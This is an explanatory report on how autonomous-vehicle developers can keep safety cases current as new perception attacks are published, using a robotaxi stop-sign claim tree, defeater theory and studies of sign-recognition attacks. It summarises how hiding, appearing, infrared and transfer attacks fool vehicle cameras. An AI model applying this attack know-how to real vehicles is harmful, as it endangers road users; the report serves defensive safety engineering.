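# Keeping autonomous vehicle safety cases current as new perception attacks are published

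## Safety cases for autonomous vehicles and the attacks that test them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) traces the practice to British rules for hazardous chemical sites in the 1980s. Nuclear, railway and military operators also write safety cases. Developers of autonomous vehicles have adopted them because an argument can cover new technology that has no agreed, fixed list of tests yet.

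Autonomous vehicles perceive the road through cameras, radars and lidars, which measure distance with laser light. A perception attack is a deliberate change to the scene, or to the signals reaching a sensor, that makes the vehicle misperceive its surroundings. Researchers publish new attacks every year, often after a company has finished its safety case and put vehicles on the road. A living safety case is one the company keeps reviewing and revising for as long as the system operates.

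### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement in the safety case that must be true for the argument to hold. Evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records, and the argument is the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for British nuclear inspectors, describes this as a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. Engineers split a broad claim into narrower ones until they can support each one directly. They also make assumptions, which they treat as true without separate evidence.

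Safety case arguments are usually inductive, meaning that the evidence supports the conclusion but doesn't guarantee it. Wagner and Carlan call an argument valid if its premises provide enough confidence in the conclusion, and sound if the premises are also true. Because the roads around a vehicle change, true premises can become false, making a sound argument unsound even if its text stays the same.

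The main standard for autonomous vehicle safety cases is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories (2020), an American standards body, first published in April 2020. Older car standards are narrower. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and ISO 21448 covers functions that fall short even when nothing has broken. The two together are insufficient for the higher levels of automation, according to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026). UL 4600 contains long lists of matters to consider, and the developer must argue that the risk is acceptable despite each of them. It sets no pass mark for driving performance.

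In its scope statement for the third edition, UL (2023) assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision, which makes perception errors more serious. In a car with driver assistance, a person who notices a stop sign can brake when the software does not. A robotaxi has no driver to correct the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task. Remote staff are little help, because failing to detect a sign does not trigger a request for assistance.

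UL leaves most of information security to other standards, although it requires a security plan and includes some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. It does cover misleading sensor data and malicious physical acts, so on a plain reading the safety case has to address a tampered stop sign. Every ADS has an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to operate. A developer may exclude snow from the ODD, but UL still expects an argument about what happens if snow falls during a trip. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who limited the ODD to unaltered signs.

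### A robotaxi at a stop sign

The small claim tree below is an illustration, far simpler than a real safety case.

| Claim | Evidence under it | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| C1: The robotaxi stops where a stop sign requires it | Track and road trials at signed junctions; simulated approaches; records of stops in service | Planning and braking work as tested once the software has registered the sign |
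| C2: The camera detects the sign in time | Detection rates on labelled images and recorded drives, broken down by distance, light and weather | Nobody has altered the sign or the light falling on it |
| C3: The stored map covers a missed detection | Survey records; checks of the map against the street; trials with sign detection switched off | The sign stood there at the last survey, and the vehicle's estimate of its own position is right |
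| C4: The test results represent the roads in the ODD | Comparison of the test data with fleet mileage by road type, weather, hour and condition of signs | The comparison includes the conditions that matter |

C2 and C3 support C1 side by side, and C4 supports the test evidence under both.

C2 can be tested only if "in time" is defined as a number. A vehicle travelling at speed *v*, with a processing delay *t* and a braking deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), with a delay of half a second and gentle braking at 2 m/s², that distance is about 36 metres. C2 then means that the camera detects the sign by the time the vehicle is 36 metres from the line. A detection at 15 metres would still count towards the detection rate, but the vehicle would have to brake hard or would miss the stop.

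C3 carries much of the weight in this tree, and a little arithmetic shows why. The vehicle misses a sign only if the camera misses it and the map also fails:

P(both fail) = P(camera misses) × P(map fails, given that the camera misses)

In a hypothetical system, the camera misses one sign in 1,000 and the map fails for one in 100 of those, so both fail for one sign in 100,000. If someone tampers with a sign so that the camera misses it nearly every time, only the map still offers protection, and the joint failure rate at that sign rises to nearly one in 100. Average failure rates reflect chance conditions such as light and weather, but an attacker does not choose signs at random. An attacker who knew that road crews had put up a new sign before the map was updated could target that sign, where the map gives no protection.

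### How sensors produce a picture of the scene

A camera records a flat image, and a neural network outputs a box, a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score for each object it finds in the image. A lidar emits infrared pulses and uses their reflections to build a three-dimensional point cloud with precise distances. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves and works well in fog and rain, but it captures shapes only coarsely.

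*SoK*, a systematic review of perception attacks (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), distinguishes two main designs for combining sensor data. Early fusion aligns raw or lightly processed data from several sensors and runs detection on the combination. Late fusion runs detection separately for each sensor and then matches the results. It typically projects the lidar's box onto the camera image and accepts a match when the area shared with the camera's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds a threshold. Planning software treats the resulting list of objects as correct when it chooses a path and speed, so an error in perception can affect braking.

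Fusion is of limited help with stop signs because lidar and radar can register a plate on a pole, but the colour and lettering that give the plate its meaning come mainly from the camera. Khan and colleagues list four studies of attacks on traffic sign recognition, and in all four the attacks target the camera. The backup in C3 is therefore a map rather than another sensor.

Two kinds of perception attack matter most for the claim tree:

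- A **hiding attack** makes a real object or sign go undetected. If it works on a stop sign and the map has no entry, the robotaxi drives through the junction and C1 is false.
- An **appearing attack** makes the vehicle detect something that is not there. The robotaxi might brake for a stop sign that does not exist, with other traffic close behind.

An attack can also make a perception system misread a sign. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which a detector consistently labelled altered stop signs as other objects, and another in which a classifier read a 30 km/h limit as 80 km/h. For C1, mislabelling a stop sign has the same effect as hiding it.

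The map protects better against attacks that hide signs than against attacks that make false ones appear. It can supply a hidden sign if the sign was there at the last survey. To guard against false signs, a developer could have the software ignore any stop sign missing from the map, but the robotaxi would then drive past real temporary signs put up by road crews. Tightening the check against appearing attacks therefore weakens C1 wherever the map is out of date.

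### How much attack research there is

Khan and colleagues searched security, computer vision, robotics and networking venues and found 124 candidate papers. They kept 48, published between 2019 and 2025, and sorted their contents into 20 attack methods. Even this reduced set averages roughly one paper every seven or eight weeks, a steady load for a team that has to check whether each one affects its own vehicles.

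More attacks have been published than the 48 counted. Gupta and Passerone describe at least two others, both on sign recognition. One causes a sign to be misclassified while it looks normal to a human observer. The other works only at night, under the vehicle's own headlights, and is inconspicuous by day. This second attack bears directly on C4, because a developer who tested sign detection mostly in daylight would have good figures but no evidence about detection under headlights at night.

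Of the 48 papers, 17 study attacks on cameras, 17 on lidars, seven on radars and seven on systems that fuse several sensors. The interference happens at a sensor's input in 41 papers and at the fusion stage in only six. Several of the fusion papers disturb just one sensor and measure whether the error remains after the sensor data are combined.

Khan and colleagues attribute the small number largely to cost and access, so it is not a sign that fusion is hard to fool. A coordinated attack needs precise timing across sensors and expensive equipment, and companies rarely open their fusion software to academics. Sixteen of the papers propose defences that rely on several sensors, but Khan and colleagues found no experiments in them showing that the fusion would withstand the attack in question. A safety case that relies on another sensor to catch an attack therefore needs evidence that it will.

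Their own demonstration of a fusion weakness is suggestive at most. They edited recorded camera and lidar data so that both showed the same non-existent pedestrian, and the model reported the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the scene. They did not test whether an attacker could produce those signals on a road. They name PointPillars as the detector, but elsewhere in the paper they list it as using lidar data alone, so it is hard to tell how much the camera contributed to the result.

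Only 15 of the 48 papers include real-world tests, and fewer vary the weather or the light. Most of the literature gives a safety team a reason to investigate C2 but does not report a measured failure at a junction.

### Where living safety cases came from

The best-known argument for keeping safety cases current comes from an aircraft accident. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), placed much of the blame on a safety case completed shortly before the accident.

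In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the air force had outsourced the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base took part, and few there knew that the document existed. The safety case left 40% of the risks open or poorly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Fuel leaks had been on record since the 1970s, and people had grown used to them. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He listed a dozen general shortcomings of safety cases, including that they sat on shelves once written and did not help anyone keep track of hazards.

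Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had, years earlier, heard complaints similar to those about the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave proposed a short "risk case", written in-house with the people who operate the equipment and maintained through its life. His proposal suggests that a "living" safety case need not be a longer one.

The benefit of safety cases is harder to establish. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) supports the view that they are crucial by citing Haddon-Cave's finding that a careful safety case would have saved the aircraft. That finding concerns a single accident, judged in hindsight. Sujan et al. (2016) point to studies that found little evidence of how well safety cases work as a regulatory tool. The argument for living safety cases rests mostly on accidents like the one Haddon-Cave examined and on the reasoning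 that a safety case for a changing system goes out of date.

Later researchers developed a method in response to this complaint. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed "dynamic safety cases" in 2015, and in 2019 McDermid, Jia and Habli contrasted the world as imagined with the world as observed. In the claim tree, C4 requires the two to match. The robotaxi's developer chose tests based on the range of road, light and sign conditions it imagined, while the fleet drives in whatever conditions actually exist.

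Wagner and Carlan's "live" safety case links each claim to current evidence and to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set thresholds. Violating a threshold counts against the claim. Each change to the vehicle's software triggers an automatic search for the claims it affects. If fleet data contradict a claim, the operator starts remedial work and may ground the fleet while engineers find the cause.

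A newly published attack does not fit this process well. Publication does not change the vehicle's software, and the fleet's measurements may stay normal because nobody has yet tried the attack on a real street. The paper may still contain a defeater, a specific reason to doubt C2 or the evidence supporting it. Somebody has to read the paper and work out which claim it affects, whether or not the law requires it.

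## How a new finding can defeat a safety claim

A paper about altered stop signs can weaken a robotaxi's safety case without showing that the robotaxi would miss such a sign. It may show that the company's tests left out an important condition, or that a good test score is weak evidence that the vehicle will stop. Safety engineers call this kind of finding a defeater, an idea they took from philosophy. A defeater can cast doubt on a claim, the evidence for it, or the step from evidence to claim.

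### From philosophy to safety engineering

Defeasible reasoning gives good grounds for a conclusion, but new information can take those grounds away. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, John Pollock developed a theory of such reasons and their defeaters from an idea of Roderick Chisholm's, and distinguished two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion. For example, if an object looks red, we have a reason to think it is red. Learning that a red lamp is shining on it undercuts that reason, although the object may still be red.

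*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) brought this idea into safety engineering by proposing that engineers judge confidence in a claim by how many of the reasons to doubt it they have eliminated. Goodenough's *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (2015) likewise describes confidence as the "absence of doubt". In the resulting method, eliminative argumentation, engineers start from the statement "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason for believing it. They also use a third kind of defeater, the undermining defeater, which is a reason to distrust the evidence. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) lists it beside Pollock's two.

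Some evidence suggests that the method finds real weaknesses. In *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) spent about three months applying it to the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. Experts at CERN, which runs the collider, confirmed every defeater the team identified and added only a handful. But the hazards in that study came from equipment and stray particles, while a robotaxi may also face people who deliberately look for weaknesses.

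Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, kept the ordinary positive argument that a system is safe and added a systematic search for defeaters. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, set out how defeaters affect the claims around them. Their standard is "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement. This is a demanding standard for a vehicle when researchers are still studying attacks on its sensors.

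### Three ways to attack a claim

The table applies the three kinds of defeater to the robotaxi's claims. All the entries are hypothetical.

| Claim | Rebutting: contradicts the claim | Undercutting: breaks the inference | Undermining: discredits the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: The robotaxi stops where a stop sign requires it | On a test track, the complete vehicle drives past an altered sign | Detecting a sign does not ensure a stop, because the software discards detections that flicker | Service records omit signs that the vehicle never registered |
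| C2: The camera detects the sign in time | The company's camera misses an altered sign until the vehicle is 15 metres from the line | The detection rate on single images does not predict detection by 36 metres on a real approach | The test images contained no altered signs |
| C3: The stored map covers a missed detection | The map lacks a sign that road crews put up last week | A match on survey day does not predict a match months later | The trials used only junctions that the company had surveyed the day before |
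| C4: The test results represent the roads in the ODD | The fleet drives at night far more than the test data do | Matching average conditions does not match the conditions an attacker would choose | The records of sign condition come from the same camera that the attack deceives |

Academic researchers rarely know enough about the company's own camera to rebut C2. But a reader can undermine the evidence for C2 with only the paper and a list of what the test images contained. A new paper is therefore more likely to cast doubt on the evidence or the inference than to contradict the claim outright.

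Bloomfield and colleagues recommend a measure that makes the problem with the test images precise. For evidence *E* and a claim *C*, it is

log [ P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) ]

Let *C* be "the camera detects altered signs in time" and *E* a 99.9% detection rate on images without altered signs. A camera that copes with altered signs is about as likely to produce that score as one that fails on them, so the ratio of the two probabilities is about 1 and its logarithm is about 0. The score is strong evidence about ordinary signs but almost no evidence about altered ones. Since the score itself is accurate, an engineer could also classify this as a problem with the inference, but the classification matters less than recording which step has failed.

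*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests answering a rebutting defeater with a subclaim that denies it, such as "the camera does not miss signs altered in this way", which needs its own evidence. An undermining defeater calls for better tests, while an undercutting one calls for a better argument that the measured quantity predicts how the vehicle behaves.

### What counts as a defeater

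A software vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, whether or not the safety case depends on it. For example, a flaw in the robotaxi's passenger screen might not affect C1 to C4. An incident becomes grounds for a defeater once someone connects it to a claim. One missed stop contradicts a claim that the robotaxi always stops, but may be consistent with a claim that allows a small failure rate.

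An assurance deficit is a gap in what the developer knows. The literature does not always distinguish it from a defeater. *SmartGSN* (2024), for example, repeats a definition under which "any knowledge gap" that prevents perfect confidence is a defeater. By that definition every safety case has many defeaters, because no test programme covers everything. This report uses a narrower definition, under which a gap becomes a defeater when something, such as an attack paper, gives someone reason to think that the untested condition would change the result.

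General worries, such as "cameras can be fooled", are harder to place in a safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues let an engineer attach even a vague concern as a "doubt", which the team must later dismiss or make more precise. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) ask for more detail. They found that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work." They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including a rationale, the affected component and the operating conditions in which the defeater applies.

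Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, point out that some published "defeaters" are only failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and they ask what the search for defeaters adds to ordinary hazard analysis. The stop sign example suggests that the search can find flaws in the argument itself. A hazard analysis should list the possibility that somebody alters the sign, but even if it does, the argument could still be flawed because the tests behind C2 contained no altered signs.

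A paper can undermine the evidence for C2 without showing that the robotaxi would fail. Suppose researchers test their altered signs only in simulation. Simulated light and distance may differ from real conditions, so the results are weak grounds for saying that the robotaxi would miss such a sign on a street. But if the effect is plausible and the company's test images contain nothing like it, the company has a reason to doubt its evidence.

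An attack on an older camera does not contradict C2 for vehicles that carry a newer one. But if the developer reused recordings from the old camera as evidence for the new one, arguing that the two behave alike, then a weakness in the old camera also counts against the new one until someone shows a relevant difference.

Other attacks would fool a human driver too, for example a board placed in front of the sign. Whether this matters depends on how the developer worded the claim. C1 does not mention human drivers, so if the hidden sign still has legal force, a robotaxi that drives past it contradicts C1. If the developer had claimed only that the robotaxi misses no more stops than a careful human, the same attack might not defeat the claim. The comparison with humans may also help justify accepting the risk, but the developer still has to record the defeater first.

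### Open, refuted, confirmed or accepted

One attack from the previous section works only at night, under the vehicle's own headlights. The company could attach it to C2 as a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues give every claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on several others is true only if all of them are true.

The headlight attack remains open until someone investigates it. Until then, C2 and the claim above it, C1, are unsupported, however strong or weak the paper is.

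The map complicates the argument because it is a backup for the camera. Bloomfield and colleagues consider a system with two redundant parts, A and B. They reject the argument "A works or B works" because a developer could then argue for A alone and ignore B. They recommend separate claims for A and B working together, A working alone and B working alone. For the robotaxi, one such claim would be that the vehicle stops when only the map registers the sign. The headlight attack does not contradict that claim, but C1 now depends on it. If the map fails for one in 100 signs that the camera misses, as in the earlier hypothetical example, the company has to argue that this rate is acceptable at an altered sign.

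The company might **refute** the defeater by placing such a sign on a track at night and finding that the camera detects it by 36 metres every time. The defeater then no longer affects C2, though Bloomfield and colleagues advise keeping it as commentary for later engineers who have the same doubt. If a later finding discredits the track test, the headlight attack counts again and C2 loses its support, even if nothing else about C2 has changed. This follows from Pollock's rule, given in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* (Koons, 2025), that a conclusion stands only if everything that defeats it is itself defeated.

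If the track test confirms that the camera misses the sign, the company has to change the vehicle, the argument or both. Bloomfield and colleagues normally mark the affected claim as unsupported rather than false, because a defeater can cast doubt on a claim without being its exact negation. A claim counts as false when its exact negation is true or the evidence points strongly against it.

If C2 were false, C1 would be unsupported but not necessarily false. The argument has the form "if C2 and C3 hold, then C1 holds", so concluding that C1 is false because C2 is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. The robotaxi might still stop because the map contains the sign.

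The company may accept the risk as **residual doubt**, but it must explain in writing why the likelihood and impact are tolerable. The rules then treat the defeater as false, and C2 and C1 regain their support. At the top of the tree, acceptance looks the same as refutation, even though the camera still misses the sign. The likelihood of an attack is also hard to estimate, because past driving is a poor guide to what someone might do after reading a new paper.

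Bloomfield and colleagues expect confirmed defeaters to be short-lived, arising while engineers develop or assess a case and disappearing once they fix it. That expectation does not suit a deployed fleet, because the vehicles keep driving while the company investigates. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI models, notes that strict use of the method would prevent deployment while any defeater remained uninvestigated. But it adds that threats discovered after deployment need a way to be investigated quickly, starting with the most significant.

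### Whether a paper counts before anyone reproduces it

Bloomfield and colleagues write that "the mere existence of the doubt calls the affected claim into question". On this view, a credible paper is a defeater from the day the company learns of it until someone answers it. A developer might prefer a stricter rule, under which a paper counts only after engineers have reproduced the attack on the product. Under Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety cases, experts judge the effect of a challenge rather than applying an automatic rule.

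Gohar and colleagues partly support the stricter rule. They want each challenge to have a rationale grounded in evidence so that frivolous ones don't take over the review, and they cite Rushby's argument that nobody can falsify a challenge without a defined scope. But they don't require reproduction on the product. Their template also allows hypothetical defeaters, along with the conditions that should prompt another look.

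If every new paper counts against the safety case immediately, the top-level claim could be unsupported most of the time. As a rough calculation, suppose papers arrive at random, on average one every 7.6 weeks, as in the review by Khan and colleagues, and the company takes 12 weeks to answer each. On average 12/7.6, or about 1.6, papers would be open at once, and the chance of having none open would be e^(−1.6), about 20%. A top-level claim that depended on answering all of them would therefore be unsupported about 80% of the time. Engineers might stop taking that status seriously, much as the Nimrod's operators got used to fuel leaks.

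The burden is far lighter for a single claim. If the company had to answer only the review's four studies of sign recognition, and took the same 12 weeks for each, C1 would be unsupported about 12% of the time. Both figures are probably too low, because the review missed some papers.

Waiting to reproduce an attack before recording a defeater can be more dangerous than recording it right away, because the fleet may keep driving with a real weakness that is missing from the safety case. Outside researchers usually cannot run the test, so the company decides when, and whether, to look for evidence against its own claim, and it could avoid recording a defeater by never trying to reproduce the attack.

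A credible paper can immediately undermine the evidence for C2, because the company only has to check whether its tests included the condition. The stronger, rebutting claim that this robotaxi misses the sign should wait for tests on the vehicle. Marking C2 as unsupported means that the argument has an unanswered objection. This does not by itself require grounding the fleet, and the company can match its response to the likely harm.

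Bloomfield and colleagues also describe a graded measure of doubt that could help a company decide what to investigate first. Doubt is one minus confidence, and by default the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in the claims beneath it. If C2 has a doubt of 0.02 and C3 a doubt of 0.03, C1 has a doubt of 0.05. If a new paper raises the doubt in C2 to 0.20, the doubt in C1 rises to 0.23. The sum does not account for the map as a backup, and strictly it applies only after the team has resolved its open defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues use the measure to direct effort and the logical rules to decide whether the claim holds.

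### Language models as a source of defeaters

Finding defeaters takes experienced staff, who may overlook weaknesses in a system they designed. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) ran an early test of whether a large language model could help. They gave GPT-3.5, since surpassed by newer models, one claim at a time and asked it for defeaters. The claims came from safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider's protection system and a small drone's battery, for which human analysts had already listed 123 defeaters. The model fully matched more than half of these and partly matched more than a third. It also proposed five plausible new ones for the drone, including repeated evasive manoeuvres, for example to escape attacking birds.

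GPT-3.5 missed 17 defeaters and had particular trouble with those challenging an unstated assumption. This is a serious weakness when the defeaters come from attack research, because C2 depends on the unstated assumption that nobody has altered the sign. Writing such assumptions into the claim tree might help a model find these defeaters, though Gohar and Lutz did not test that.

Graydon and Lehman, who work at NASA, surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments and concluded that the studies had not shown the models to be effective. The example arguments were small academic ones, and they predated the models' training cut-off, so a model might have reproduced published answers. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for human analysts.

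In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, Viger (2025) later examined whether engineers find model-generated defeaters useful, by assessing 171 of them and running a trial with eight practitioners. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their safety cases, and about 5% contained errors beyond repair. People and the model each found defeaters that the other missed, which suggests using a model as a second check after engineers have made their own list.

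Viger argues that a model's mistakes are relatively harmless when it generates defeaters, because a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt rather than false confidence. That holds only while engineers keep looking for defeaters themselves. If they treat the model's list as complete, its omissions create false confidence. Unnecessary doubt also creates work under the rules of Assurance 2.0, because each generated defeater that engineers attach to a claim leaves the claim unsupported until someone dismisses the defeater.

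Judging the output is difficult even for experts. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined two reviewers' scores for the 171 defeaters. The reviewers had rated how specifically each one stated what was wrong, where and why. Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. On the "why" scores for an adaptive cruise control system, the reviewers agreed on 42 of 75 defeaters, or 56%, when chance alone would give about 57%. Kappa was −0.024. The best result across both systems was 0.442. Gohar and Lutz had reported a kappa of 0.81, but their reviewers had the easier task of deciding whether a generated defeater matched one on an existing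 list.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier on expert ratings to score defeaters automatically. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.84. The classifier learned to predict how the experts would rate a defeater's wording, so a defeater it scores highly may still be false. A stronger language model might write better defeaters, but engineers would still need to agree on which ones matter.

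None of these experiments gave a model a new attack paper and asked which claims the paper affected. The closest is Viger's preliminary work on finding the parts of a safety case that need revision after a system changes. The models did well when the change was tightly constrained, such as replacing one standard argument pattern with another throughout the case. Connecting a paper on headlights to both C2 and C4 takes more interpretation.

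## Deciding whether a published attack defeats a claim about a particular vehicle

A new attack paper can undermine the evidence for C2 on the day it appears. The company's safety team still has to work out whether the robotaxi would drive past the altered sign, because researchers mostly test freely available detectors rather than a company's own vehicle. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticizes studies of perception attacks for measuring success in such different ways that their results cannot be compared. It adds that few studies establish whether an attack makes a vehicle do anything dangerous.

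The team can use six questions, beginning with those that cost least to answer.

| Question | Where to find the answer | What a firm "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the attack touch a claim? | The claim tree | The safety case needs no answer to the paper |
| 2. Do the sensor, software and ODD match? | Parts lists, software versions, the paper's test conditions | The attack does not apply to the current vehicles |
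| 3. Could an attacker get the necessary access? | The paper's assumptions about the attacker | The attack is less likely, but the weakness may still exist |
| 4. Does the attack transfer to the vehicle's model? | Bench tests on the company's own detector | This version of the attack does not contradict C2 |
| 5. Does the error survive tracking, the map and fusion? | Recorded drives, replayed through the full software | C2 may be false, but C1 still holds |
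| 6. Does the vehicle's behaviour change? | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | C1 holds in the tested conditions |

If an answer is uncertain, the team goes on to the next question. An attack transfers if it works against a model other than the one it was designed on. Tracking links detections in successive camera images so the software can follow an object over time. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle's steering and braking change what its sensors receive next, as on a real road.

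Question 4 is about model-level success, meaning how often an attack fools the perception model on single images or scans. Questions 5 and 6 are about system-level success, meaning how often the attack changes what the complete vehicle reports or does.

### Matching the paper to the vehicle

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses near-infrared light, which people cannot see, to fool traffic sign classifiers. The paper reports high success rates in tests of 12 models on two signs, at distances of up to 20 metres and in varying light. A robotaxi that misreads a stop sign fails to stop, so the attack is relevant to C2. It is also relevant to C4 if the company has never tested its cameras under infrared light.

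Whether the attack applies to the robotaxi depends on its cameras. A filter that blocks near-infrared light would stop the attack, but the company would have to confirm that every vehicle has the filter, including those with replacement cameras. It should also record the filter as its reason for ruling out the attack, so that it knows to reassess the attack if it later changes the cameras.

The distance at which an attack was tested also matters. In the earlier example, a robotaxi travelling at 40 km/h needs 36 metres to stop gently, or about 16 metres if it brakes hard at 6 m/s². Tests at up to 20 metres cover the last few metres in which the robotaxi could still stop, but not the earlier stretch where it should already have detected the sign. If the software identifies the sign correctly at 36 metres and keeps that result, a false reading at 20 metres may have no effect.

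Some attacks add little to what the safety case must already cover. According to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), self-driving cars have to cope with stop signs that blow over in the wind and with junctions where a sign is missing, so designers already need a safe way to handle missed signs. C3 in the claim tree covers this handling. An altered sign may still be worse than a fallen one, because the attacker can choose the junction and a road crew may take longer to notice a sign that looks normal.

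Appearing attacks, which make a robotaxi detect a sign that isn't there, contradict the claim that the robotaxi does not brake without cause. They don't contradict C1, because a robotaxi that stops for a nonexistent sign may still stop at every real one. The small claim tree leaves out the claim about braking without cause, but a real safety case would need it.

### Access and transfer

An attacker needs physical access to the scene. For a hiding attack, this usually means altering the real sign or the light that falls on it. An appearing attack can go on a billboard, the back of a vehicle or a pedestrian's clothes, so the attacker doesn't need to touch a road sign (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*).

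The attacker also needs some knowledge of the perception model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows how the model works inside, while in a black-box attack they can at most see its inputs and outputs. Robotaxi companies keep their models secret, so an outsider would normally design the attack on a freely available substitute, called a surrogate, and rely on the attack transferring to the company's model. Secrecy makes a successful attack less likely, but it doesn't remove the weakness, and a company can't be sure its model will stay secret.

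Attacks vary widely in how well they transfer between detectors. In a digital simulation, Ma and colleagues tested SIB, a 2019 attack, on eight detectors. It succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector its designers had used, but in only 0.5% to 20.4% on the other seven. Ma and colleagues' own attack, DiffSign, averaged 82.7% across the same eight detectors, ranging from 42.0% to 100%. A safety team that dismissed DiffSign because SIB had transferred badly would have been wrong about most of these detectors.

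The company can determine whether a published attack works on its own vehicles more easily than an outside researcher can, because it can run the attack images through its own detector. It can also run a harder test by tuning the attack to that detector. If the tuned attack also fails, the company can be much more confident than if it had tried only the published images.

### Tests on four commercial cars

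*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large test of published sign attacks on cars that people can buy. The researchers chose four car models that recognise traffic signs and three hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar detectors in the physical world. They designed the attacks on two academic detectors and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They ran each of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times.

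The researchers drove at 5 mph on a rooftop, in bright afternoon sun, and watched the driver's display. If the display showed the sign correctly, they counted the attack as a failure. They measured what the cars displayed, so the results do not show whether any of the cars would have braked.

Wang, Xie and colleagues found that the attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations they tested. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. But the attacks that did work had a 100% success rate against the stop sign function of one car. An earlier paper had reported that one of the three attacks worked on a commercial car, but Wang, Xie and colleagues found that this success did not generalise across the models they tested.

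For most of these cars, the 51.6% success rate in the literature would have been a poor reason to conclude that the car misses altered stop signs. An attack's high success rate against a perception model may not defeat C1, and a safety team that treated it as proof against C1 would often be wrong.

The 6.67% would be just as misleading for the manufacturer of the car that failed every time. It is an average over cars from several manufacturers, and no robotaxi company runs such a mixed fleet. The vehicles in a robotaxi fleet are usually near-identical and run the same software, so an attack that works on one will probably work on the rest.

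Other companies cannot easily find out whether they share the weakness. Wang, Xie and colleagues informed the companies concerned but kept the cars anonymous, publishing five model names, one of them a decoy. So a company that buys its camera system from the same supplier as the vulnerable car would have to run its own tests. The cars also had driver assistance rather than an ADS, so the results give a robotaxi company a reason to test its vehicles but no estimate of how those vehicles would perform.

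### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Wang, Xie and colleagues found a likely reason for the low success rate. After detecting a sign, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they had passed it, which the researchers call spatial memorization. In one test, they showed a car a stop sign for one second and then hid it, and the car still displayed the sign 60 seconds later. A stored map is unlikely to explain the failed attacks, because the signs stood on a rooftop and would not appear on a road map.

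A simplified calculation shows how much this memory matters. Let *n* be the number of separate moments on the approach at which the car could detect the sign and remember it. Let *p* be the chance that the attack works at any one of those moments. If the moments are independent, the chances of system-level success are:

- hiding attack: *p*ⁿ
- appearing attack: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A hiding attack has to work every time the car looks for the sign, because the car remembers a sign after a single detection. An appearing attack has to work only once.

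| Chance of success at each moment (*p*) | Hiding attack | Appearing attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack that works on nine out of ten single images hides a real sign on only about a third of approaches, but makes a false sign appear on almost all of them.

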